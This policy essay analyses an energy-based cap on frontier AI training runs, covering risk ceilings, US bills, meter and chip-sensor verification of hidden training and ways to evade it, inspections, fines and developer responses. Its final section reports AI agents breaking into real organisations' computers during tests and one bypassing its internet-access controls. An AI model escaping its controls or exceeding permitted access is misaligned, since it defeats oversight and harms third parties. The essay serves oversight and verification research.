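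The regulator can avoid some of the uncertainty about the future model by inspecting the developer's security, shutdown procedure and staff, which already exist before the run starts. It can also require safeguards suited to the most capable model in the forecast range. If the developer thinks its model probably won't be able to help build a weapon, but might, it would have to protect the weights as if the model could. A wrong forecast would then often lead to unnecessary security, which is much better than too little security for a dangerous model.

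On this view, the first approval certifies that a developer is ready for a range of outcomes, and the evidence about the model itself comes from tests at checkpoints during training. A single approval for the whole run would be granted before most of that evidence exists. Staged approval still fails if an ability appears between two tests, or if the model becomes dangerous in a way nobody thought to test.

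### Limiting assessed risk instead of energy

A regulator could limit risk directly instead of limiting resources. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred option, the government would appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access to each leading company. The assessors would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a set future period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The company could operate as it chose as long as that average stayed below a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

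The 1% figure comes from a worked example with three leading companies, in which regulation reduces the overall chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Three companies each carrying a constant 1% monthly risk would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project admits that the 1% ceiling is enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and an AI takeover would be far worse than a plane crash. The group still thinks that 1% could be hard to achieve.

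A risk ceiling rewards companies for safety choices that don't count under an energy cap. A company could lower its assessed risk by using a safer but less efficient method, spending more on monitoring, or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. Under an energy cap without a safety condition, the less efficient method would use more of the allowance and leave the company worse off. A safety condition corrects this only for developers who want to exceed the cap.

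The drawback is that nobody can measure risk with a meter. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company exceeds the ceiling because of one person's judgment. It then has a strong reason to pressure that assessor, and the AI Futures Project concedes that institutions struggle to resist such pressure. It also warns that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a compute limit that applies to everyone.

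Under an energy cap tied to safety standards, a training run's measured energy use determines whether it needs approval, but people still decide whether its safety case is good enough. They could be wrong, politically motivated or unduly influenced by the companies they regulate. Written standards and a right of appeal reduce the risk of abuse. A fixed energy threshold also limits disputes to a small number of large runs, but it misses dangerous models trained with less energy.

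Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft bill the company was circulating in October 2026 would let the government block a model's release or use only when the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

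According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an independent evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that neither Commerce nor any other agency could halt a model on its own. Developers would also have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models and report incidents.

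California's SB 53 uses harm figures to define the risks, however distant, that a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same figures to set the level of danger the government must show before it can intervene.

| | What the government acts on | Who has to make the case | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cap with permission | A plan to use more than 100 GWh | Developer | The run does not start |
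| AI Futures' risk ceiling | Estimated risk above a set level | Assessors | The average estimate decides |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Work continues |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of one of three kinds | Commerce Department, before a judge | The model stays in use |

Anthropic's approach protects developers from arbitrary orders. Requiring a judge and a demanding test would make it harder to stop a model for political reasons, and a developer could invest in a large run without fearing that an official might refuse it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls cut off access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

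But the draft would do little about the danger that an energy cap is meant to address. A training run that has not started can hardly pose an imminent risk, and neither can a half-trained model on a locked server. The FRONTIER Act goes further because its orders could restrict development and internal use, but those orders would also require a present or impending risk. Fathom supports the bill but also wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent. For irreversible harms, I find the argument for acting early stronger than the case for waiting, provided the regulator must give reasons and a court can review them.

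### The federal bills in early December 2026

Congress has passed none of these proposals. Keith (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | What it covers | Main power over a model | Latest known position |
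|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and have a high-earning operator | Orders to slow or shut down after an incident | In committee |
| Senate draft | Leading AI developers | Blocking unsafe models | Under negotiation in September |
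| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Court-ordered halt for imminent risk | Shown to lawmakers in October |

The FRONTIER Act may change considerably. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach a vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

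That revision could decide whether a state may adopt an energy cap with a safety condition. The original bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and a safety standard would probably need all three. States also face political resistance from Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with a 10^26 trigger died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

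The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold by training cost, at $100 million. At two dollars per H100-hour, that buys 50 million chip-hours, which use about 75 GWh at 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The threshold therefore falls between the energy levels at which the example rule requires notice and permission, although a developer could use more energy before reaching it if computing became cheaper.

The Senate proposal is the hardest to assess because its sponsors were still negotiating when the press described it. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) described a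 "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In mid-October, The News International still described it as a draft by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, and there is no sign they had introduced it by early December.

A duty of care comes closest to the safety condition of an energy cap, because it requires developers to prove they have taken "reasonable steps" even when there is no emergency. If Congress gave the Commerce Secretary the power to demand this proof, a later law could require it before any training run above 100 GWh. That law would still need a written standard, because developers would have little idea from "reasonable steps" what to build before applying, and the regulator would have little to cite when refusing an application.

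## Who would verify the energy figure and the safety claim?

Permission to use 240 GWh means little unless somebody checks that the developer stayed within that limit, and that its safety evidence is true and describes the model the run produced. No single organisation can easily check both the energy use and the safety evidence. The electricity company meters the power but does not know what the chips were computing, and most of the people who do know work for the developer.

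### What each party can check

| Who | What they can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Electricity delivered to a site | Which run used it; power from private generators |
| Data-centre or cloud operator | Chips in use, hours, network traffic, the customer's identity | Work the same customer does with another operator |
| Independent auditor | Training records, security, safety tests and the model itself | Sites and runs that the developer conceals |
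| National regulator | Reports from all the others, compared across companies | Machines abroad, without foreign help |
| International body | Chips and sites in member states, on agreed terms | Countries outside the treaty; sites that a member hides |

Cloud operators have the most useful routine records. The Joint Research Centre study notes that these operators already collect data on customers' work for billing and performance monitoring. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, and keeps them busy for weeks, is probably training a large model. The number of chips, their speed and the hours rented give only an upper limit on the size of the run, because the customer may have used some of that time for other work. The records are also weaker evidence when the developer owns the data centre.

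About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a European regulator would often need another government's help to get these records. The study suggests that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud provider for the data and submit it as proof of compliance.

Under a treaty, a government might help its own developers break the limit, so an international body could not rely on that country's utility or regulator. It would need its own instruments at the site, or rights of access that the country had accepted in advance.

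### One declared run, checked three ways

Suppose a developer gives notice of a run on 60,000 H100s lasting 42 days, or 1,008 hours. It says the run will stay below 100 GWh, so it does not apply for permission. The regulator can check the size of the run in three ways:

1. **From the electricity.** At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the cluster draws 90 megawatts and uses about 91 GWh.
2. **From the chips.** Each chip runs for about 3.6 million seconds at 4 × 10^14 operations per second. All 60,000 together perform about 8.7 × 10^25 operations.
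3. **From the model.** If it has 700 billion parameters and the developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, then 6 × parameters × tokens gives 8.4 × 10^25 operations.

The two compute estimates differ by less than 4%, and both fit the energy figure. The 91 GWh figure assumes full power throughout the run. At the 70% average that EPRI cites, the meter would record about 64 GWh. Only a reading outside that range would need an explanation.

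| Finding | Possible innocent cause | What else to suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Meter records 140 GWh | Other work at the same site | About 32,000 undeclared chips |
| Meter records 40 GWh | Much more efficient chips than declared | A private generator or a second site |
| Model estimate is 4 × 10^25 | Chips achieved only 18% of peak speed | Undeclared training data or another model |
| Model estimate is 2 × 10^26 | Faster, low-precision arithmetic | More chips or a longer run |

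In the last case, each chip would have had to sustain about 92% of its 16-bit peak speed, far above what large runs usually achieve.

None of these findings proves a violation, but each gives the regulator a specific question to ask. The Joint Research Centre study treats a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That margin is too wide for a permission rule, since a run declared at 91 GWh would pass even if it had used 900 GWh. Even the ordinary twofold disagreement between methods could put the run at 182 GWh. The regulator can therefore use compute estimates to detect a large understatement, but only a meter can show whether this run exceeded 100 GWh, and the developer would need to put the training machines on a separately metered supply.

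The comparison also fails if one developer supplies all the numbers, because the developer can make false figures agree. According to the study, checks of this kind cannot reliably detect fraud without access to the hardware. A regulator could make fraud harder by taking each number from a different party: the energy from the utility, the chips and hours from the operator or chip seller, and the size of the model and its data from an auditor.

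Another method proposed in the study is to use a model's test scores to estimate how much compute it needed. This requires no confidential information, so regulators could use it for spot checks. But it would also cast suspicion on honest developers with efficient methods, such as OpenAI with GPT-5.

### Separating training from inference

The site's total energy use would have been much the same if the 60,000 chips had spent those 42 days answering customers' questions. Total energy also doesn't show how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, based on measurements on A100 chips, that energy readings limit hidden computation only weakly unless the verifier can add other checks, such as re-running the declared work.

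The pattern of power use over time is more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results before the next step. Power rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second. Inference lacks this steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. Monthly bills and 15-minute readings are too coarse to show these swings.

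In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a facility-wide meter could detect this rhythm. Slow or overheating chips hold up the others and make the frequency drift, so their software tracks the changing frequency, a technique also used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaging over no more than half a second.

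They also tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work in each step so much that the rhythm broke up. In small experiments, the most effective version required 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Using it to evade an energy cap would be partly self-defeating, because a 90 GWh run would grow to about 174 GWh.

These results come from simulated power data, and the inference part of the simulation rests on the researchers' assumptions. Other repetitive work, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions, could trigger a false alarm. An operator could also use batteries to flatten the swings without slowing its training. The method detects training but does not measure the size of a run, which an energy cap would require because a site may be allowed to train small models. A regulator could multiply the hours of detected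 training by the site's power to get an upper bound on the energy used. If a 90-megawatt site showed the rhythm for 30 of the 42 days, the detected training could have used at most 65 GWh.

Sensors on individual chips give a more detailed signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in five-second samples. Training stood out mainly because updating the parameters draws noticeably less power than the calculations before it.

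Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, read once a second. The method needs no new equipment and no access to the developer's code, model or data. But the operator controls the software that reads these measurements, and so could forge the results or replay old ones.

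In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU doing permitted work, then looked for anything that differed from it, so the verifier needs no examples of cheating. The check found every hidden episode of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

| Study | Source of the readings | Result | Result against the hardest disguise |
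|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected in a five-minute sample | 27% of five-minute samples, but 87% of runs within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 98% accuracy | 43% |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip, compared with permitted work | All 188 hidden episodes detected | None, if training contaminates the comparison recordings |

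The last failure takes little effort to cause. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of calibration recordings made the check miss all of one kind of hidden training, without raising any alarm on permitted work. To prevent this, inspectors would have to control the machine while they made the recordings.

The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect was training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, mixed with ordinary inference, and Rahman and Tajdari found the same. Such training is a poor way to build a large model from scratch, so the low detection rates matter more for post-training than for a 100 GWh first phase. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Both probe studies used a single chip, and nobody has yet shown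 that such sensors work across a cluster of 60,000 chips.

### Finding a run that nobody declared

All these checks start from a site the regulator already knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. The search involves accounting for all use of known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden one.

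The Joint Research Centre study suggests that cloud companies should identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a map of large clusters, using company announcements, reports of large chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy tracking. A developer could still split its work among several cloud companies, so regulators would have to combine those companies' records.

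The map would need to include fairly small sites. The 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 60,000-chip cluster in the example is below that threshold, yet it could pass 100 GWh in 47 days. A site drawing a steady 11.4 megawatts uses 100 GWh in a year, so a register for the example rule would have to start at about that size to cover every site that could reach the permission line within a year.

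Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. They designed these approaches for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That scale roughly matches the example rule's notice line of 10 GWh, which 3,000 H100s use in about three months.

| Approach | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected logs of their work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and operators may have to replace insecure chips |
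| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Inspectors probably need their own trusted computers to re-run samples |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
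| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, cyber operations and intercepted signals | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |

The chip logs would need protection from tampering by the operator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure part of the chip that signs its measurements with a secret key. The verifier can then confirm which device produced the measurements without access to the customer's code or data.

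The approaches that rely on people could start soonest. According to the Joint Research Centre study, the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower protections to reports of violations. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could evade the technical approaches until engineers improve them substantially. They also warn that intrusive monitoring could expose trade secrets and concentrate power, and recommend limiting it to large-scale computing.

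### Private power and divided runs

A utility may have no record of a training run if the data centre generates its own electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power supplied the first stages of xAI's Colossus site and Meta's Orion. The law therefore has to require the data centre to meter power from every source at the point where it enters the computing halls. Private generation on the scale of a gigawatt leaves other traces, because a gas plant of that size needs a large pipeline.

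Epoch AI also worked out how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would process part of every batch of data, and the sites would combine their results before updating the model. The 4,800-kilometre fibre network linking them would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Network delays would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Nvidia has already tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

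A run that large would be hard to hide from a regulator with meters. It would use 24,000 GWh in 100 days, and even the smallest site, at 300 megawatts, would use 720 GWh. A smaller run divided among many sites would be harder to detect. If a developer spread 120 GWh evenly over 24 sites for 100 days, each site would draw about 2 megawatts and use 5 GWh, which is half the amount that requires notice, even though the whole run needs permission.

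The connections between the sites might reveal a training run split across them. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection could send the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters within a second. A developer training a larger model would need dedicated fibre, which involves contracts and permits, unless it found a way to exchange updates less often. A regulator could ask for those records and for each developer's total energy use at every site it owns or rents. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus where they can get the power, so a regulator would have reason to ask about an unusual spread of small, closely linked sites.

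### Energy checks that already exist

The European Union's reporting scheme covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment (DLA Piper, 2024). A site of that size uses about 4.4 GWh a year at full power, so it would need more than two years to reach the example rule's notice line. The scheme therefore covers practically every European site that matters for an energy cap. Operators report figures including energy consumption, installed power, floor area and data volumes to a central database, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved*.

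The scheme would still be little help in stopping a run. The first reports were due in September 2024 and covered 2023, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre industry's association. A run that began in January 2023 could have been over for more than a year by then. Operators also have to report only the computing equipment they installed after 6 June 2024, and the published indicators do not separate training from inference. A European Commission (2026) draft would use the data to give data centres energy labels, which would help customers compare sites but would not show what the chips were used for.

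Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, does treat blockchain computing separately. Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's new framework for digital currency miners* reports that the company had received requests for more than 18,000 megawatts after a surge of interest from cryptocurrency miners. The energy regulator approved a special class of customer. Hydro-Québec now requires provincial government authorisation for blockchain projects of 50 kilowatts or more, and those customers must reduce their consumption when it tells them to. If a customer applies for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds within five years of connection that the customer is using the site for blockchain computing, different charges can apply.

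This shows that a utility can attach conditions to what a customer computes. But the category depends on equipment "dedicated to cryptographic calculations", which an inspector can recognise. An AI chip can train a model at night and serve customers the next morning, so inspecting it would not show how its owner uses it. In February 2026, Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* also proposed a separate rate for large data centres, but to recover the cost of supplying them.

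North American grid-reliability rules offer a better model for continuing checks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees binding standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid. Its system combines scheduled audits, spot checks, regular data submissions, self-reports, investigations and complaints. An energy cap could use the same mix, with monthly readings from every large site and surprise visits to a few. However, NERC's auditors check that the grid is reliable and secure, and do not assess what a data centre's customers compute.

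### Checking the safety claim

A developer could accurately report the energy used in a training run, then give the auditor a weaker model than the one it trained. Baker and colleagues therefore consider separately whether the declared training produced the tested model and whether the test results are genuine.

A developer can connect a model to its training by saving copies of the parameters at intervals and recording the data used between them. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training on computers they trust, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. Suppose the 91 GWh run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If the inspectors repeat 20, they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one false interval, and the test uses roughly 1.8 GWh. If the developer has falsified only ten, the chance falls to about 18%.

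This method would not reveal training that the developer left out of the record, so inspectors would also have to compare the declared work with the metered total. Baker and colleagues list unsolved research problems, including how to test for code and data designed to fool such repeat checks.

Laws are beginning to include outside checks of safety work. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a state registry of AI auditors. A registry would help a regulator identify auditors and exclude firms with a record of bad work. It would not by itself show that an auditor can judge a biological-weapons test or find a weakness in a data centre's security. An energy-cap law would need separate qualifications for people who check meters and people who evaluate models.

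In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company could watch tests as they happen and talk to the staff who ran them, whereas an annual auditor mostly has to reconstruct events from records. But a voluntary arrangement leaves the company free to choose its evaluators, limit what they see, or send them away. If an energy permission depended on their findings, the regulator would have to appoint or approve the evaluators, and they would need the right to report to it without asking the company first.

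### Inspection powers and fines

The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than a voluntary agreement could. Under Article 91, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who can get access to the model and its source code. These powers are more useful for checking the safety claim than the energy figure, because checking training compute directly requires access to the machines, according to the Joint Research Centre study. An energy-cap law would have to add a right to enter data centres and install meters.

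Verification would also need a rule for developers who refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a country will not cooperate, and that an agreement on AI could make refusal itself a violation. The AI Act already lets the Commission fine developers who ignore a request for information, give misleading answers or deny access for an evaluation.

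The maximum fine for a general-purpose model developer is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 91 GWh run in the example would cost about $121 million at two dollars per chip-hour, or about $61 million at the Joint Research Centre study's figure of about $7 million for 10^25 operations. For a start-up with little revenue, the €15 million maximum is less than a third of the lower estimate. At the higher estimate, the maximum fine exceeds the cost of the run only if the company's turnover is above about $4 billion.

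A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, five times the cost of the run. If it thought it had a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $60 million. Better detection would therefore add as much deterrence as a higher fine. California's SB 53 sets a much lower maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, less than 2% of the run's cost on either estimate.

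A fine also leaves the developer with the model. The Commission can order a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall it, but the company could still use the model internally for research or to train a successor. After an illegal training run, the regulator would need the power to have the saved parameters locked away or destroyed, and inspectors would have to confirm that no copies remained in use.

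## What would the rule cost developers, and how would they respond?

Few developers train models large enough for these penalties to affect them. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Using that much compute on H100s takes about 10 GWh, which is the example rule's threshold for notice. Only two of the models, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, or about 100 GWh.

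### Who would fall under the rule

Twelve developers made those 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The rest came from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, France's Mistral, Saudi Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu.

The count is uncertain near both thresholds. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models reached 10^25 FLOP. It estimated the compute of many closed models from their test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so its developer might have needed only to give notice. Five other models used 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and would have stayed under 10 GWh if trained on B200s.

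A later table from Epoch AI adds Grok 4, far above the permission line, and GPT-5, which falls between the two lines at about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It gives no compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September, but companies may have trained larger models without disclosing the compute they used.

The number of large models should grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Fewer models would cross a comparable energy limit than a compute threshold, because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity.

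### The bill for a 100 GWh run

At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 100 GWh run costs $8 million. Renting the chips, power included, costs about $133 million at $2 per H100-hour, so electricity is about 6% of the bill, and would be 12% if the electricity price doubled. A developer that stops at 100 GWh mainly loses the model it did not train and the time it spends waiting for permission, and loses very little on electricity.

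A 100-megawatt cluster costs about $3.2 million a day at the same rental price. If it stood idle for six weeks while the regulator considered an application, the wait would cost as much as the run. The developer would probably use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, which would recover some of the money.

Losing a lead over competitors could cost more. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch AI's index of model capabilities for about a year, but no later model has led for much more than three months. A three-month wait for permission could therefore take up all the time a new model would have been in the lead.

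The cost of compliance itself looks smaller. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects it to be a small fraction of development costs. He argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and that they do so once or twice a year, after long planning that already includes risk assessment. He gives no figure, but we can make a rough estimate from the 240 GWh application described earlier. The main project would cost $320 million in chip time, the pilot models $36 million and the compute reserved for testing about $6 million. The pilots and testing would therefore add 13% to the cost of the main project, or less if the developer would have trained the pilots anyway.

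Security could cost much more than testing. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level at which a company can probably stop criminal hackers. Companies would need considerably stronger security than the third level if a safety standard required protection against foreign intelligence services.

### Runs sized to fit under the line

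A developer can avoid the application by making its run slightly smaller. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the many ways to count compute give companies a reason to game the count and keep models just below a threshold. Regulators who know this may then audit training practices closely, which takes up both sides' time without making anyone safer.

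Developers would have more reason to shrink a run to avoid applying if it were only slightly over the limit. A developer that cuts a 110 GWh run to 99 GWh gives up a tenth of its compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about five weeks of progress makes up the difference, which may be quicker than waiting for a decision. Making up for a cut from 240 GWh to 99 GWh would take nearly ten months. The rule would therefore probably produce a cluster of runs between 90 and 100 GWh, while developers planning much larger runs would apply.

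There is no good evidence yet that developers limit the size of training runs to stay below a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the AI Act's threshold. That could be a coincidence, and the estimate could easily be wrong by more than 3%. DeepSeek's previous models used less than half as much, so its training compute was rising towards the threshold anyway.

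### Spending moved to inference, post-training and data

A developer that stops a training run at the 100 GWh limit can still use its chips to improve its models in other ways, and a company like OpenAI would have a great deal of compute left for this. OpenAI's computing fleet could draw about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. At full power, it would use 100 GWh in just over two days.

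*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the AI Act nor the revoked US executive order imposes any duty on inference. It lists four routes to strong capabilities below a training threshold, taken from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each task. The training run would then use 1 GWh instead of 100 GWh, too little to require even notice.

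The hundredfold saving is possible but has not been measured, and every answer would take more energy. If the smaller model needed ten times as much energy per answer, in a service that would otherwise use 0.85 GWh a day (about what Bornstein and Bedi estimate for OpenAI), the extra inference would use up the 99 GWh saved on training in 13 days. This route therefore suits a model with few users, such as one that a company keeps for its own research. That is awkward for a safety rule, because internal research models are among those a regulator would most want to see.

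Even without a cap, developers have begun to rely more on post-training and inference. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons before it answers, and to the much smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics. They put post-training at 10% to 20% of a model's training compute by 2025, compared with about 1% when legislators first wrote compute thresholds. EPRI reports that OpenAI and Google have divided their power about equally between training and inference, and that reasoning models may shift the balance towards inference. The shift is therefore technically practical, but this evidence doesn't show how much further a cap would push it.

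If the rule counted all the energy that goes into a model, developers would gain little by moving work to post-training. They could more easily move it to data generation, because a company can generate data before deciding which model to train. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the biggest weaknesses of a temporary pause, since companies could use the time to stockpile data for later training.

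### Training abroad, and older models

A 100 GWh run needs only a 100-megawatt site for six weeks, so a company with large data centres in several countries could move it to another country without building anything. That would avoid a law that covers only data centres in the United States, but not one that covers American companies wherever they train. The second kind of law would apply to much of the world's AI hardware, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

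A country can also apply its rules to models sold there, as the European Union does, but those rules would not cover a model trained abroad and used only inside the company. Belfield suggests restricting access to the most advanced chips. Under this proposal, companies that refused oversight could not accumulate large numbers of these chips, and countries without an approved system of regulation could not import them. This would make relocation much harder, but it would require an international agreement and years of work on tracking chips.

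Some developers would keep older models in service for longer. According to Epoch AI's table, OpenAI released six models, GPT-5 through GPT-5.5, between August 2025 and April 2026. Under a rule that adds the energy used for every update to a model's total, a company could continue at that pace only while its allowance lasted. After that it would have to apply, start again from a smaller base model, or leave the old model unchanged.

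An old model loses value quickly if competitors keep improving theirs, so this response is more likely when the rule binds all of them. Its effects on safety are mixed. People know more about the weaknesses of a model that has been in use for a year, but its developer may be less able to retrain it when a new weakness is found.

### Large firms and small ones

Supporters of size-based limits expect them to spare small organisations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this among the main advantages of a compute threshold, because leading models cost millions of dollars to train and usually need specialised hardware. A university that trains a 1 GWh model would have no duties under the example rule.

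Safety paperwork would add proportionally more to the costs of companies close to the notice line. Suppose it requires staff costing $5 million a year. For a company whose only large project is a 100 GWh run, that adds about 4% to the cost of the chips. For one with a single 10 GWh run, which costs about $13 million, it adds 38%. Unless the duties at 10 GWh are light, the rule will push companies such as Mistral to stop just short of the line or join a larger firm.

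At 100 GWh, the advantage of size comes mostly from experience. A large developer can use the same security team, test methods and legal staff for every application, while a newcomer has to pay for all of them before its first big run. The newcomer might instead train its model through a company that already has approval, or sell itself to one. Computing power was becoming more concentrated even without such a rule, with the same five companies holding 63% of the world's total in early 2024, so it would be hard to tell how much of any later consolidation the rule had caused.

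### What happened when companies stopped training in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work in the summer of 2026 after their systems broke into real organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, six days later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

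OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around its controls on internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

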